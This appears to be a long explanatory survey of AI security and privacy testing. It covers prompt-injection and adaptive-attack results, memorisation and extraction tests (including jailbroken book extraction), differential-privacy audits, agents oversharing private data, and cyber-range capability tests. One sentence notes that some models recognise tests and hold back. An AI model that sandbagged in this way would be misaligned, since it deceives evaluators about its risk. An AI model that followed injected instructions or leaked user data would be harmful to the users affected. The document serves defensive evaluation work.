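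The announcement gives the ratio but not the rates behind it. Twelve times as likely could mean 12 per cent against 1 per cent, or 60 per cent against 5 per cent, and a firm choosing a model would want to know which. The announcement also quotes the US commerce secretary celebrating American dominance, so the centre was hardly impartial. Later results support the finding that models differ enormously, but the differences don't consistently match the models' countries of origin.

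### Why fixed attacks mislead

Developers can train a model to resist known attacks, but attackers can respond by writing new ones. A test that keeps using the old attacks will then show improvement even if the model is no better at resisting the new ones.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, describes tests of an agent powered by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In AgentDojo, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. CAISI staff and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of AgentDojo's workspace tasks to develop new attacks for that model. The best new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time on the workspace tasks they had held back. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, so an attacker might not need to know much about the particular application.

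Adaptive attacks change in response to the target. People can adapt them, or software can generate an attack, measure how close it came to succeeding, and use the result to generate a better one. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind ran such software against successive versions of its Gemini model.

Google trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of prompt injection. Attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92 per cent of the time on that model but only 18 per cent on the new one. Shi and colleagues then adapted their attacks to Gemini 2.5. The success rate reached 94.6 per cent in a test that used a shared calendar entry to try to extract a passport number, and 53.6 per cent in a similar email test. The researchers acknowledge that without the adaptive tests they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

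The training still helped when combined with another defence. When the researchers also added a warning after the outside content, telling the model not to reveal private information, the attack success rate in the calendar test fell from 94.6 to 6.2 per cent, compared with 10.8 per cent for the older model with the same warning. However, the warning may also stop the assistant from sharing private information with someone when the user legitimately wants it to.

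Testers should run both attacks adapted to a defence and older attacks prepared without it, because the software that adapts attacks can get stuck. Shi and colleagues compared the two kinds 24 times, and the unadapted attacks did better in eight of those comparisons.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, applied this reasoning to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some defences added instructions to the prompt, others trained the model on known attacks, and others used a separate detector or a hidden check. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. Against MetaSecAlign, the success rate rose from 2 per cent with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 96 per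 cent with adaptive ones. Against each of the detectors, adaptive attacks succeeded at least 71 per cent of the time.

They also held a competition with more than 500 participants. The participants collectively succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of them.

These figures are for a strong attacker. The researchers set no tight limit on computing power, and when they attacked detectors, their software had access to the detector's confidence score, which outsiders often lack. They also tested the defences mainly one at a time. A firm that combines several defences and gives attackers little feedback might get better results, but it would have to show this with its own adaptive test, because the original designers had learned almost nothing from low scores on fixed attacks.

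### Results from 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful without any sign of it appearing in the agent's reply to the user. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

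These rates measure something different from those of Nasr and colleagues, which look far worse. The competition counted every attempt, including beginners' failures and early drafts of attacks that later worked. An automated search counts as a success if any of its attempts breaks the scenario.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports that attacks which beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way around. Testers can therefore learn more from a few attacks that beat a robust model than from a large collection that beat weak ones.

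As of October 2026, adaptive tests still produced much higher attack success rates than fixed tests. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks, with up to 64 attempts at each. The original attacks succeeded on 0.49 to 4.00 per cent of tasks, and the adapted attacks on 30.66 to 95.41 per cent.

| Test | Target | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 81% |
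| Shi and colleagues, May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 | 18% | Up to 94.6% |
| Nasr and colleagues, October 2025 | MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| *BrowseSafe++*, October 2026 | Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| *BrowseSafe++*, October 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |

The rows use different tasks and budgets, so only comparisons within a row, or between the last two rows, are very informative. The last two rows show that fixed attacks can rank models in the wrong order. GPT-5.5 looked about four times as secure as Sonnet 5 under fixed attacks but failed about twice as often as Sonnet 5 under adaptive ones. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) reports the same problem with comparisons of jailbreak defences. On one of the two models tested, a fixed benchmark ranked two defences in the wrong order.

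How often attacks succeed also depends on the attacker's goal. Adapted attacks got Sonnet 5 to give a false or manipulated answer on 40.57 per cent of the relevant tasks, but got it to change something in an application on only 7.90 per cent. The second figure is the more relevant one for a firm whose agent can make purchases.

Developers have responded by automating the attacks. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models while training those models to resist, and used it to make GPT-5.6 more secure. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 as highly robust to prompt injection, but acknowledges that the attacking model was trained less on images and other media, attacks spread over several turns, and jailbreaks.

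Google DeepMind's latest tests suggest that such attackers need constant updating. By autumn 2026, attacks from the public competition succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. To test whether this meant the problem was solved, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, gave 16 AI agents a total of 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios and let them share notes and scores. An attack succeeded if the target made a specific tool call unrelated to its task, such as recording a health measurement when it was supposed to be booking a tutor.

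Google's own Gemini 4 Argon did best, resisting in 66 of the 100 scenarios. Three Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted in one, as did Google's older Gemini 3.6 Flash, so a model's country of origin is a poor explanation for the gap CAISI found in 2025.

The strength of the attacker made a large difference. Gemini 4 Argon withstood the first 150 tries in all 100 scenarios when Google used its Flash models as attackers. A copy of Gemini 4 Argon broke through in 13 scenarios within 150 tries and in 34 by the end. A developer that tests a new model only with an older attacker could easily get a perfect score.

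These results probably overstate the danger to users. Most of the attackers' goals were harmless, and a model that can be persuaded to record a health measurement might still refuse to steal a password. The team chose such goals to test only whether a model follows the wrong person's instructions, and argues that an attacker could combine several harmless steps to cause harm. They also switched off the defences that Google normally uses to protect Gemini. With those defences on, attacks succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios in a smaller test of Gemini 3.6 Flash, which used a weaker attacker and only 25 tries.

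Defences outside the model can hold up even when the model itself fails. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on attacks that lasted for 500 rounds. Every defence that relied on the model's own judgement eventually failed. The strongest lasted between 247 and 277 rounds, so a test that stopped after 200 would have missed those failures. Output filtering let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging for protecting secrets, but a filter can't undo a payment that the agent has already made.

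### How repeated attempts change the risk

Even an attack that succeeds only 1 per cent of the time will probably work if the attacker can keep trying. With 100 independent attempts, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and with 300 it is about 95 per cent. An attacker who can reach many people needs only one attempt per person. At the same rate, one email sent to a million users of an assistant would hijack the assistant for about 10,000 of them.

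Repeated attempts at the same attack are not fully independent. CAISI tested attacks for five attacker goals, with an average success rate of 57 per cent. When it tried each attack 25 times, an average of 80 per cent succeeded at least once. If each attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. Some attacks evidently kept failing on the same task however often the testers repeated them.

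Attackers are more likely to succeed if they vary their prompts than if they repeat the same one. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) estimates that, against one small model, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 99.6 per cent with varied prompts and 93.6 per cent with the same prompt. The samples were small, so the exact gap is uncertain. In the public competition, Dziemian and colleagues found that successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

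By the same arithmetic, testers need about 300 independent attempts without a single success to be 95 per cent confident that an attack succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time. They should also count each attacker goal separately, as CAISI recommends, because an average can hide a high success rate for a serious goal such as running malware. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want reports to state what the attacker could do, how often the attack worked and what damage resulted, so that readers know which attacker the rate applies to.

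The firm running the application has some control over how many attempts an attacker gets. For example, it can block a sender after a few suspicious messages. It can also require a person to approve any payment the agent proposes, so a successful attempt may still achieve nothing.

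## How are models tested for leaks of private data?

Prompt injection tests show whether an outsider can make an assistant hand over data. But an assistant can also leak personal data when nobody is attacking it. The data may come from the model's weights, the material it reads during a task, or stored conversations, and each source needs its own tests.

| Where the data is | Example of a leak | How testers look for it |
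|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | The assistant recites an address from old support tickets | Canaries, membership inference and extraction tests |
| Material it reads while working | It mentions a colleague's medical leave in an email to a client | Realistic tasks that mix necessary and sensitive information |
| Stored conversations | It brings up a user's illness in a letter to their bank | Planted details that testers try to retrieve from other accounts or in the wrong setting |

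Most of the research concerns leaks from the weights, since memorised records are so hard to remove.

### Canaries and exposure

During training, a language model can memorise some passages word for word. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) lists conditions that make this more likely or easier to detect, including duplicated text, larger models and longer prompts. Rare or unique text, such as account numbers and phone numbers, is also at risk.

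In *The Secret Sharer* (2018), Carlini, Liu and colleagues added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the text. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the model completed the number. It did so even though it was much too small to store all its training data and the researchers had stopped training before the point where models usually start to memorise at the expense of general learning.

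They then developed a way to measure the problem by adding made-up records, or canaries, to the training data. One canary read "The random number is" followed by nine random digits. After training, the testers calculate how probable the model considers the canary and every other number they might have chosen. The canary's rank is its position in this list, with the most probable number first. Its exposure, measured in bits, is:

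exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank)

For a secret with a million possible values, this gives:

| Canary's rank | Exposure | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 bits | An attacker's first guess would be right |
| 1,000 | About 10 bits | The attacker would need 1,000 guesses |
| 500,000 | 1 bit | The typical result if the model learned nothing about the canary |
| 1,000,000 | 0 bits | The model considers every other value at least as likely |

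Each extra bit of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs, so how serious a given exposure is depends on how many possible values the secret has. An exposure of about 10 bits gives away a three-digit code completely but leaves roughly a million guesses for a nine-digit number.

In the nine-digit experiment, the canary ranked first out of a billion possible numbers. The runner-up differed from it by one digit and was about 15 times less likely under the model. But a casual user probably wouldn't have found the canary, because it began with 2 and the model's most likely next digit after "The random number is" was 0. Exposure is a strict measure, designed for an attacker who can see the model's probabilities and is willing to search.

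Checking a billion alternatives is slow, so testers can compare the canary with a random sample instead. If it ranks above every alternative in a sample of 1,000, its exposure is probably above 8 bits (at 95 per cent confidence), but the sample can't show how far above. Carlini and colleagues fitted a statistical curve to the sample to estimate higher values.

Google used the method to test Smart Compose, which suggests ways to finish sentences in emails and was trained on messages from millions of users. The researchers inserted canaries between one and 10,000 times among a billion training sequences. The rarest canaries had negligible exposure, and those inserted 10,000 times reached only about 10 bits, far too low for the researchers' best methods to extract them. The results helped the team decide how much the model could safely learn from any small group of users.

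A small translation model did much worse, fully memorising a canary after four insertions. Memorisation also depends on the training method. Carlini and colleagues found that models with similar accuracy could differ enormously in how much they memorised, so a developer may be able to reduce leaks by choosing different training settings.

Canaries are useful only if they resemble the data that needs protection. Random strings stand out, which makes them easy to detect in a strong model, but a lightly fine-tuned model may not learn them. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) had a language model that had not seen the private data write unusual but readable canaries in the same style. They recommend adding the canaries to the training run that produces the final model, since a separate test run costs more. Because the canaries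 don't describe real people, testers can inspect and repeat them freely.

The effect of repetition should be tested separately. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that a secret becomes much easier to extract once it has appeared often enough in the fine-tuning data, but that the number of repetitions needed varies substantially between models and even between training runs. The imaginary broadband company therefore can't rely on other people's results to determine a safe number. It could insert some made-up customers once, some five times and some 20 times, to cover the range of how often real customers appear in its tickets.

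### Membership inference

An attacker who already has a person's record can still learn something private by finding out whether it was in the training data. For example, if a clinic trains a model only on the notes of its HIV patients, anyone who can show that a person's note was in the training data learns that the person has HIV.

The simplest attack checks how well the model predicts the record, since models usually predict text better if they have trained on it. But they also predict ordinary sentences well without training on them. Stronger attacks correct for this by training "reference" models, some with the record and some without, and checking which group the target model's behaviour resembles.

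The attack gives each record a score and flags it as a member if the score is above a threshold the attacker chooses. The true positive rate is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. Suppose a clinic trained a model on the records of 1,000 of a city's 100,000 residents, and an attacker tested every resident. An attack with a 50 per cent true positive rate and a 10 per cent false positive rate would flag 500 patients and 9,900 other people, so any one flag would probably be wrong. An attack with a 5 per cent true positive rate and a 0.01 per cent false positive rate would flag 50 patients and about 10 other people. The second attack is much worse for the 50 patients it flags, because the attacker can be fairly confident about each of them.

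Researchers report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, often 1 per cent or less, because averages can hide an attack that reliably identifies a small share of members of the training data. One common average, the AUC, is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. An attack that identified 1 per cent of members with certainty and guessed about everyone else would have an AUC of only about 0.505. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) argues that accuracy and AUC can also overstate leakage, because a high score may come from quirks of the dataset and not from memorisation.

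This happened in several early tests on large language models. Their AUCs of about 0.8 looked alarming, but critics rejected them because of how the testers had chosen the text. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) explains that the testers used text from before the model's training cutoff as members and newer text as non-members. The two groups differed in date and often in topic, so an attack could do well by detecting mentions of recent events. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that "blind" methods, which don't use the model, can far outperform published attacks on the same tests. When other researchers matched the two groups properly, the attacks often barely beat guessing.

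It was still unclear whether language models leak little information of this kind or the attacks had been too weak. Most of the attacks had used no reference models, because training even one large model is expensive. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters each, and used 128 reference models for each main attack.

The stronger attack worked, but not very well. When the researchers trained models in the usual way, with one pass through an amount of data suited to the model's size, the AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest model. More passes through the data increased the risk, and the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 to 0.797 after ten passes. Firms often train on a small fine-tuning set several times, so customers whose data is in that set may be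 at greater risk than people whose data appeared once in pretraining.

These were small models by current standards, and the attacker had unrealistic help, including knowledge of the training setup and a supply of similar data. The results are best read as a rough upper limit on what weaker attacks could achieve against similar models. They are a less reliable guide to any one person's risk, because a different random ordering of the data could change whether the attack identified a particular record. Records that the model saw late in training tended to be more vulnerable.

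Newer tests avoid the problem of mismatched dates. Wang and colleagues take a saved version of a model from partway through training. They count text the model has already processed as members and text from the same collection that it hasn't yet processed as non-members. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) match the two groups on three characteristics and search the training data to confirm that the non-members aren't in it. Both methods need a model whose training data is public, which rules out most commercial models. A developer testing its own model can do better by creating a set of similar canaries and randomly choosing which to add to the training data and which to hold back.

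### Extraction tests

In an extraction test, testers try to get the model to output the private text itself. In the standard version, they give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and check whether it produces the other 50.

This can give false reassurance about chatbots, which tend to answer a message instead of continuing it. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tested gpt-3.5-turbo, a model then used in ChatGPT. With their earlier prompting method, only 0.02 per cent of its output tokens belonged to long passages copied from a large collection of web text. Then they found an unusual prompt that made it abandon its chat style, and used it to recover more than 10,000 different training passages for $200. They checked 15,000 outputs for personal details such as phone numbers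 and email addresses, and found memorised ones in 16.9 per cent.

The researchers could confirm only details that were already in public web data, which limits the harm to the people concerned. They also told OpenAI about the flaw 90 days before publishing, and the prompt didn't work on the other commercial models they tried. Their more lasting finding was that chat training had mostly hidden the memorised text without removing it. When they ran the standard test on 1,000 long passages that they knew the model had memorised, the chat model completed 3.5 per cent of them, while a closely related model without the conversational training completed 75 per cent. A developer should therefore run extraction tests on the base model as well as the finished chatbot. Outsiders usually can't test the base model, because developers of closed models seldom release it.

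Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, showed that the problem had survived into 2025. They gave four commercial models the opening words of well-known books and repeatedly asked them to continue. To avoid counting coincidences, they counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. These are their results for the first Harry Potter book:

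| Model | Share of the book recovered | Jailbreak needed? | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes | $1.37 |

The table is not a ranking of the models, because the researchers used different settings for each one and reported their best run. Most of their other attempts recovered no more than 10 per cent of a book. As a check, they tried a novel published after all four models had finished training, and the method, as expected, failed on every model.

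A famous book is also easier to extract because copies and quotations of it are all over the internet, whereas a private person's address may appear only once. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how easily someone could extract that address, but stronger evidence that refusals and output filters can't be relied on to stop a model from outputting memorised text. European data protection authorities also consider how likely extraction is when deciding whether a model counts as anonymous.

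Testers can also make the opposite mistake and count a model's correct guess as a leak. If a company's addresses all follow the pattern firstname.lastname, a model can produce a correct one for an employee it has never encountered. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured this error by testing an open model, OLMo 2 32B, on Wikipedia passages from before and after its training cutoff. When the model had to produce only ten tokens, it completed 7.54 per cent of the passages it had trained on and about 1.84 per cent of those it hadn't, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions could be ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent.

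Researchers distinguish between text that a model has memorised and text that someone could realistically extract from it. By comparing *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer novel by the same author, they found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5 per cent of the book. But only 12.3 per cent would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some of the rest was so improbable that it would take longer than the age of the universe to appear. A useful extraction result therefore needs a comparison with text the model has not seen and a stated number of attempts.

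A model can reveal that it trained on a record even when it is very unlikely to recite it, so testers can't assume that a membership test and an extraction test will give the same result. Hayes and colleagues looked at the 1,000 records that their attack ranked as most likely to be in the training data. Of these, 713 were in the training data, but even the easiest of those to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success.

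### Differential privacy and how to audit it

When these tests find nothing, a better attack might still succeed. Differential privacy sets a limit that holds against any attack, however clever. It requires that adding or removing one record make very little difference to the model that training produces. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record, and any set S of possible trained models. The guarantee is:

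P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

Here ε (epsilon) limits how much the record can change the probabilities, so a smaller value means more privacy. δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases that break the limit. The usual method limits each record's influence on the result by changing the training algorithm. At every step, the algorithm computes how each example would change the weights, caps the size of that change, combines the changes and adds random noise.

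To audit the guarantee, testers run a membership inference attack. Let S be all the models for which the attack would declare that a certain record was in the data. If the record really was there, the probability of this is the attack's true positive rate (TPR). If it wasn't, the probability is the false positive rate (FPR). The guarantee therefore implies:

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Suppose an attack detects 8 per cent of the canaries in the training data and wrongly flags 1 per cent of those the testers held back. If δ is close to zero, e^ε must be at least 8, so ε is at least ln 8, or about 2.1. This result would cast doubt on a developer's promise of an ε of 1.

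Sampling error weakens this conclusion. With 3,000 canaries in each group, as Mitchell and colleagues used, the testers could be 95 per cent confident only that ε is above about 1.6, which would still contradict a promised ε of 1. With 100 canaries in each group, the same percentages would mean eight detections in one group and one in the other, and the lower limit on ε would fall to roughly zero.

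Early audits trained a model many times, with and without one record, which would take too much computation for a large language model. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) describes a method that trains the model only once. The auditor flips a coin for each of many canaries (test records) to decide whether to include it in the training data, trains the model, and then guesses which canaries were included, skipping uncertain cases if needed. If the model has a differential privacy guarantee with ε = 1 and a negligible δ, even the best attack should get no more than about 73 per cent of its guesses right on average. A significantly better score is evidence that the guarantee is false.

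*UniAud* (2025) points out that even when the mathematics is correct, a mistake in the way the software selects examples, caps their influence or adds noise can make the real risk higher than the stated limit. An audit can catch such mistakes, but a low result doesn't prove that there are none. In tests on image models with a promised ε of 8, *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) could demonstrate an ε of only 0.12 to 0.15 with random canaries and about 0.39 with specially designed ones. The true figure could be anywhere between the audit's result and the promised limit, so a firm shouldn't advertise the audit result as its level of privacy.

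### What VaultGemma protects

When Google released VaultGemma in 2025, the 1-billion-parameter model was the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. By the formula above, an attack with a 1 per cent false positive rate could detect at most about 7.4 per cent of the protected records.

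The guarantee protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, rather than whole documents or people. Google joined short documents together and split long ones, so information about one person might be spread over several sequences. It also included some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. By the standard calculation, seven copies raise the limit on ε from 2 to 14. Since e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million, the guarantee no longer rules out an attack that detects every such document almost without error, although this doesn't show that such an attack exists.

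Google also ran an extraction test on about a million training passages and detected no memorisation, even when it accepted completions that differed slightly from the original. It detected some memorisation in every ordinary Gemma model it tested for comparison. Finding none in a million passages suggests a true rate below about three per million for that test, so the model seems to do considerably better in practice than its guarantee requires for repeated text.

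This protection made the model less capable. The table compares VaultGemma's percentage scores with those of an ordinary Gemma model of the same size and GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

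Google says VaultGemma is about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Privacy doesn't account for the whole gap between it and Gemma 3, which also had a newer training recipe. But the large loss in general knowledge makes sense, because a training method that learns little from any one person's record also learns little from an obscure fact that appears only once. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports a test of factual accuracy in which VaultGemma averaged 43.2 per cent on AI topics, compared with 51.9 per cent for Gemma 3 1B and 27.7 per cent for GPT-2.

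A firm could apply differential privacy only while fine-tuning, which is much cheaper. This would protect the broadband company's tickets but not anything the original model had memorised in pretraining. The company would also need to choose the right unit to protect. A guarantee for each ticket would protect a customer with 12 tickets far less than a guarantee for each person.

### Agents that share too much

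Differential privacy in training doesn't protect data that an agent reads while it works. For example, the agent could look up a customer's file and paste all of it into an email. Access controls help, but the agent may need the file for its task, so testers must decide which parts it may share and with whom.

Many tests use contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, privacy depends on whether information moves in a way that suits its setting. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists five features to check: whose information it is, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is and on what terms it is shared. For example, a patient's test results can properly go to their doctor, but not to a bank officer considering the patient for a loan.

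*CI-Work* (2026) turns this into a test for workplace agents. Each of its 125 scenarios contains four pieces of information that the agent needs for its task and four that it should not share. As in AgentDojo, testers can then spot an agent that looks safe only because it does nothing useful. Violation rates ranged from 15.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9 per cent for Grok-3. Agents leaked more when sending information up the company hierarchy than down it, and generally leaked less to outsiders than to colleagues. A firm that tested only emails to outsiders could easily underestimate how much its agent leaks.

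The exact rates depend on how GPT-5.2, which also wrote the scenarios, marked the answers. People might judge differently what a manager is entitled to know.

Newer models still have this problem. In an example from *AgentCIScope* (2026), a human resources employee asks an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to send an update about a job candidate. The agent collects information from emails and documents, then includes sensitive details that the recipient doesn't need. Across its tests, the paper found that agents protect obvious identifiers, such as credit card numbers, far better than information whose sensitivity depends on context, such as personal preferences. Software that scans outgoing messages for card numbers would miss leaks of this context-dependent information.

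The definition of a leak also varies between tests. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) reports that the AgentDAM benchmark counts any use of the sensitive data it supplies as a leak, regardless of who receives it. The same message could be acceptable under a test that takes context into account. A firm comparing two agents should therefore use scores from the same benchmark.

The other participants in a conversation can also affect how much a model leaks. PrivacyFlow cites evidence that assistants leak substantially more in group chats, where every detail must be suitable for everyone present. *Got a Secret?* (2026) found that agents become more likely to reveal sensitive information after seeing other agents do so. A test with one agent, one user and one task would miss both effects.

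The broadband company could give its assistant a customer file and ask it to book a technician. The technician needs the address and a description of the fault, but not the file's notes that the customer is behind on payments and recently left hospital. Testers would write down in advance which details belong in the booking, run the task many times with different customers, and record both private details that were leaked and necessary ones that were left out, such as the address.

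### Stored conversations

Some assistants keep notes from earlier conversations so that users don't have to repeat themselves. These notes can lead to the same kind of unsuitable sharing, and testers can look for it in a similar way. For example, a tester might tell the assistant about an illness one day and ask it to draft a loan application the next. The application shouldn't mention the illness, but the assistant should take it into account if the tester asks for help preparing for a hospital appointment.

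A longer exchange gives the assistant more chances to leak private data. *Loose Lips* (2026) introduces a benchmark for conversations between agents, because earlier tests didn't separate the effects of the dialogue from those of each agent's role and ability.

Testers also need to check that one user's conversations stay separate from another's. They can plant a unique made-up phrase in one account, then try to retrieve it from a second account through the chat window and features such as search and shared links. Next, they delete the conversation and try again from the original account. The phrase may remain in the assistant's notes, or in the logs that providers keep to detect misuse, which reduces users' privacy.

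If the provider trains new models on its users' conversations, it can add canary conversations beforehand and measure their exposure in the new model.

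## How are models tested for malicious use?

Providers keep logs to detect misuse, such as a user asking for help breaking into a company's network or making a weapon. Before release, testers run capability tests with the model's safeguards off to see whether it could help someone do serious harm. They also run safeguard tests, with the safeguards on, to see whether the model would still give that help.

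### Why the two tests differ

If testers left the safeguards on while measuring ability, a model that refused to plan an attack would get the same score as one that had no idea how to. The difference matters after release. Someone may discover a new jailbreak or steal the weights, and then the model's lack of ability is the only protection left. So testers try to find the most that an attacker could get out of the model. They give it suitable tools, plenty of computing time and several attempts, because a half-hearted test would make the model look safer than it is. (Some models also recognise tests, and may hold back.)

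In a safeguard test, testers use the product as a customer would, with its refusals, filters and account checks in place, and try to get harmful help from it. A developer needs both results to judge the risk.

| Dangerous ability | Safeguards | What the developer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Little | Easy to get past | A jailbreak would be embarrassing, but an attacker would gain little |
| Little | Held during the test | The risk is low, and the safeguards may be stricter than necessary |
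| Serious | Easy to get past | The model isn't ready for release |
| Serious | Held during the test | The risk depends on how long the safeguards last, so testing has to continue |

Usually only the developer can switch off a closed model's safeguards, so outsiders need its cooperation to run a capability test.

Much of this testing concerns weapons and cyberattacks. NIST's draft guidance on misuse, AI 800-1, quotes an executive order whose listed risks include models that make it substantially easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and models that enable powerful cyberattacks on many targets.

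### Question sets and simulated attacks

The cheapest capability test is a set of questions with known answers. A biology question, for example, might ask why a laboratory procedure failed. Governments also use such sets. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the data and testing company Scale AI published DualChem in October 2026, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. CAISSI is CAISI's new name.

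A low score on a good question set is fairly reassuring, because a model that doesn't know the subject probably can't teach it. A high score is harder to interpret, because a beginner using the model may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) notes that leading models already outperform experts on several biology benchmarks. But experts wrote many of those questions in technical language.

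Simulated tasks come closer to real attacks, and they suit cybersecurity because the model can carry out the whole attack itself. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* used three increasingly realistic sets of tasks. Each "atomic" challenge tests one well-defined skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. CyScenarioBench requires the model to carry out a complete attack and recover from its mistakes. In FrontierCyber, the model looks for unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

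| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra also solved 20 of the 22 atomic challenges at least once. A developer that had used only those would have seen that the model was very capable but learned little about its limits. FrontierCyber's difficulty labels are rough, though. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so what people find difficult may be a poor guide to what a model finds difficult.

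### The UK's hardest simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with weaknesses that an attacker must exploit one after another. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to work out how to reach the goal on its own.

One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company with about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI also counted the steps completed in each attempt. Mythos Preview averaged 22, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Counting steps gives testers earlier warning than counting only complete attacks, because a model that reliably gets halfway would otherwise score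 zero.

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a route through it. This avoids an important objection to earlier ranges, that a model could succeed by finding a planted solution.

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both OpenAI models had broken into the Zero Energy network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. It had earlier achieved the best result in a comparison on The Last Ones, an easier range, but that result gave little indication of how far behind the next models it would be.

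GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, so AISI can be 95 per cent confident that the model's true success rate under these conditions is above about 78 per cent. The quickest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The median cost was $168, far less than a firm would pay a team of specialists for the same job.

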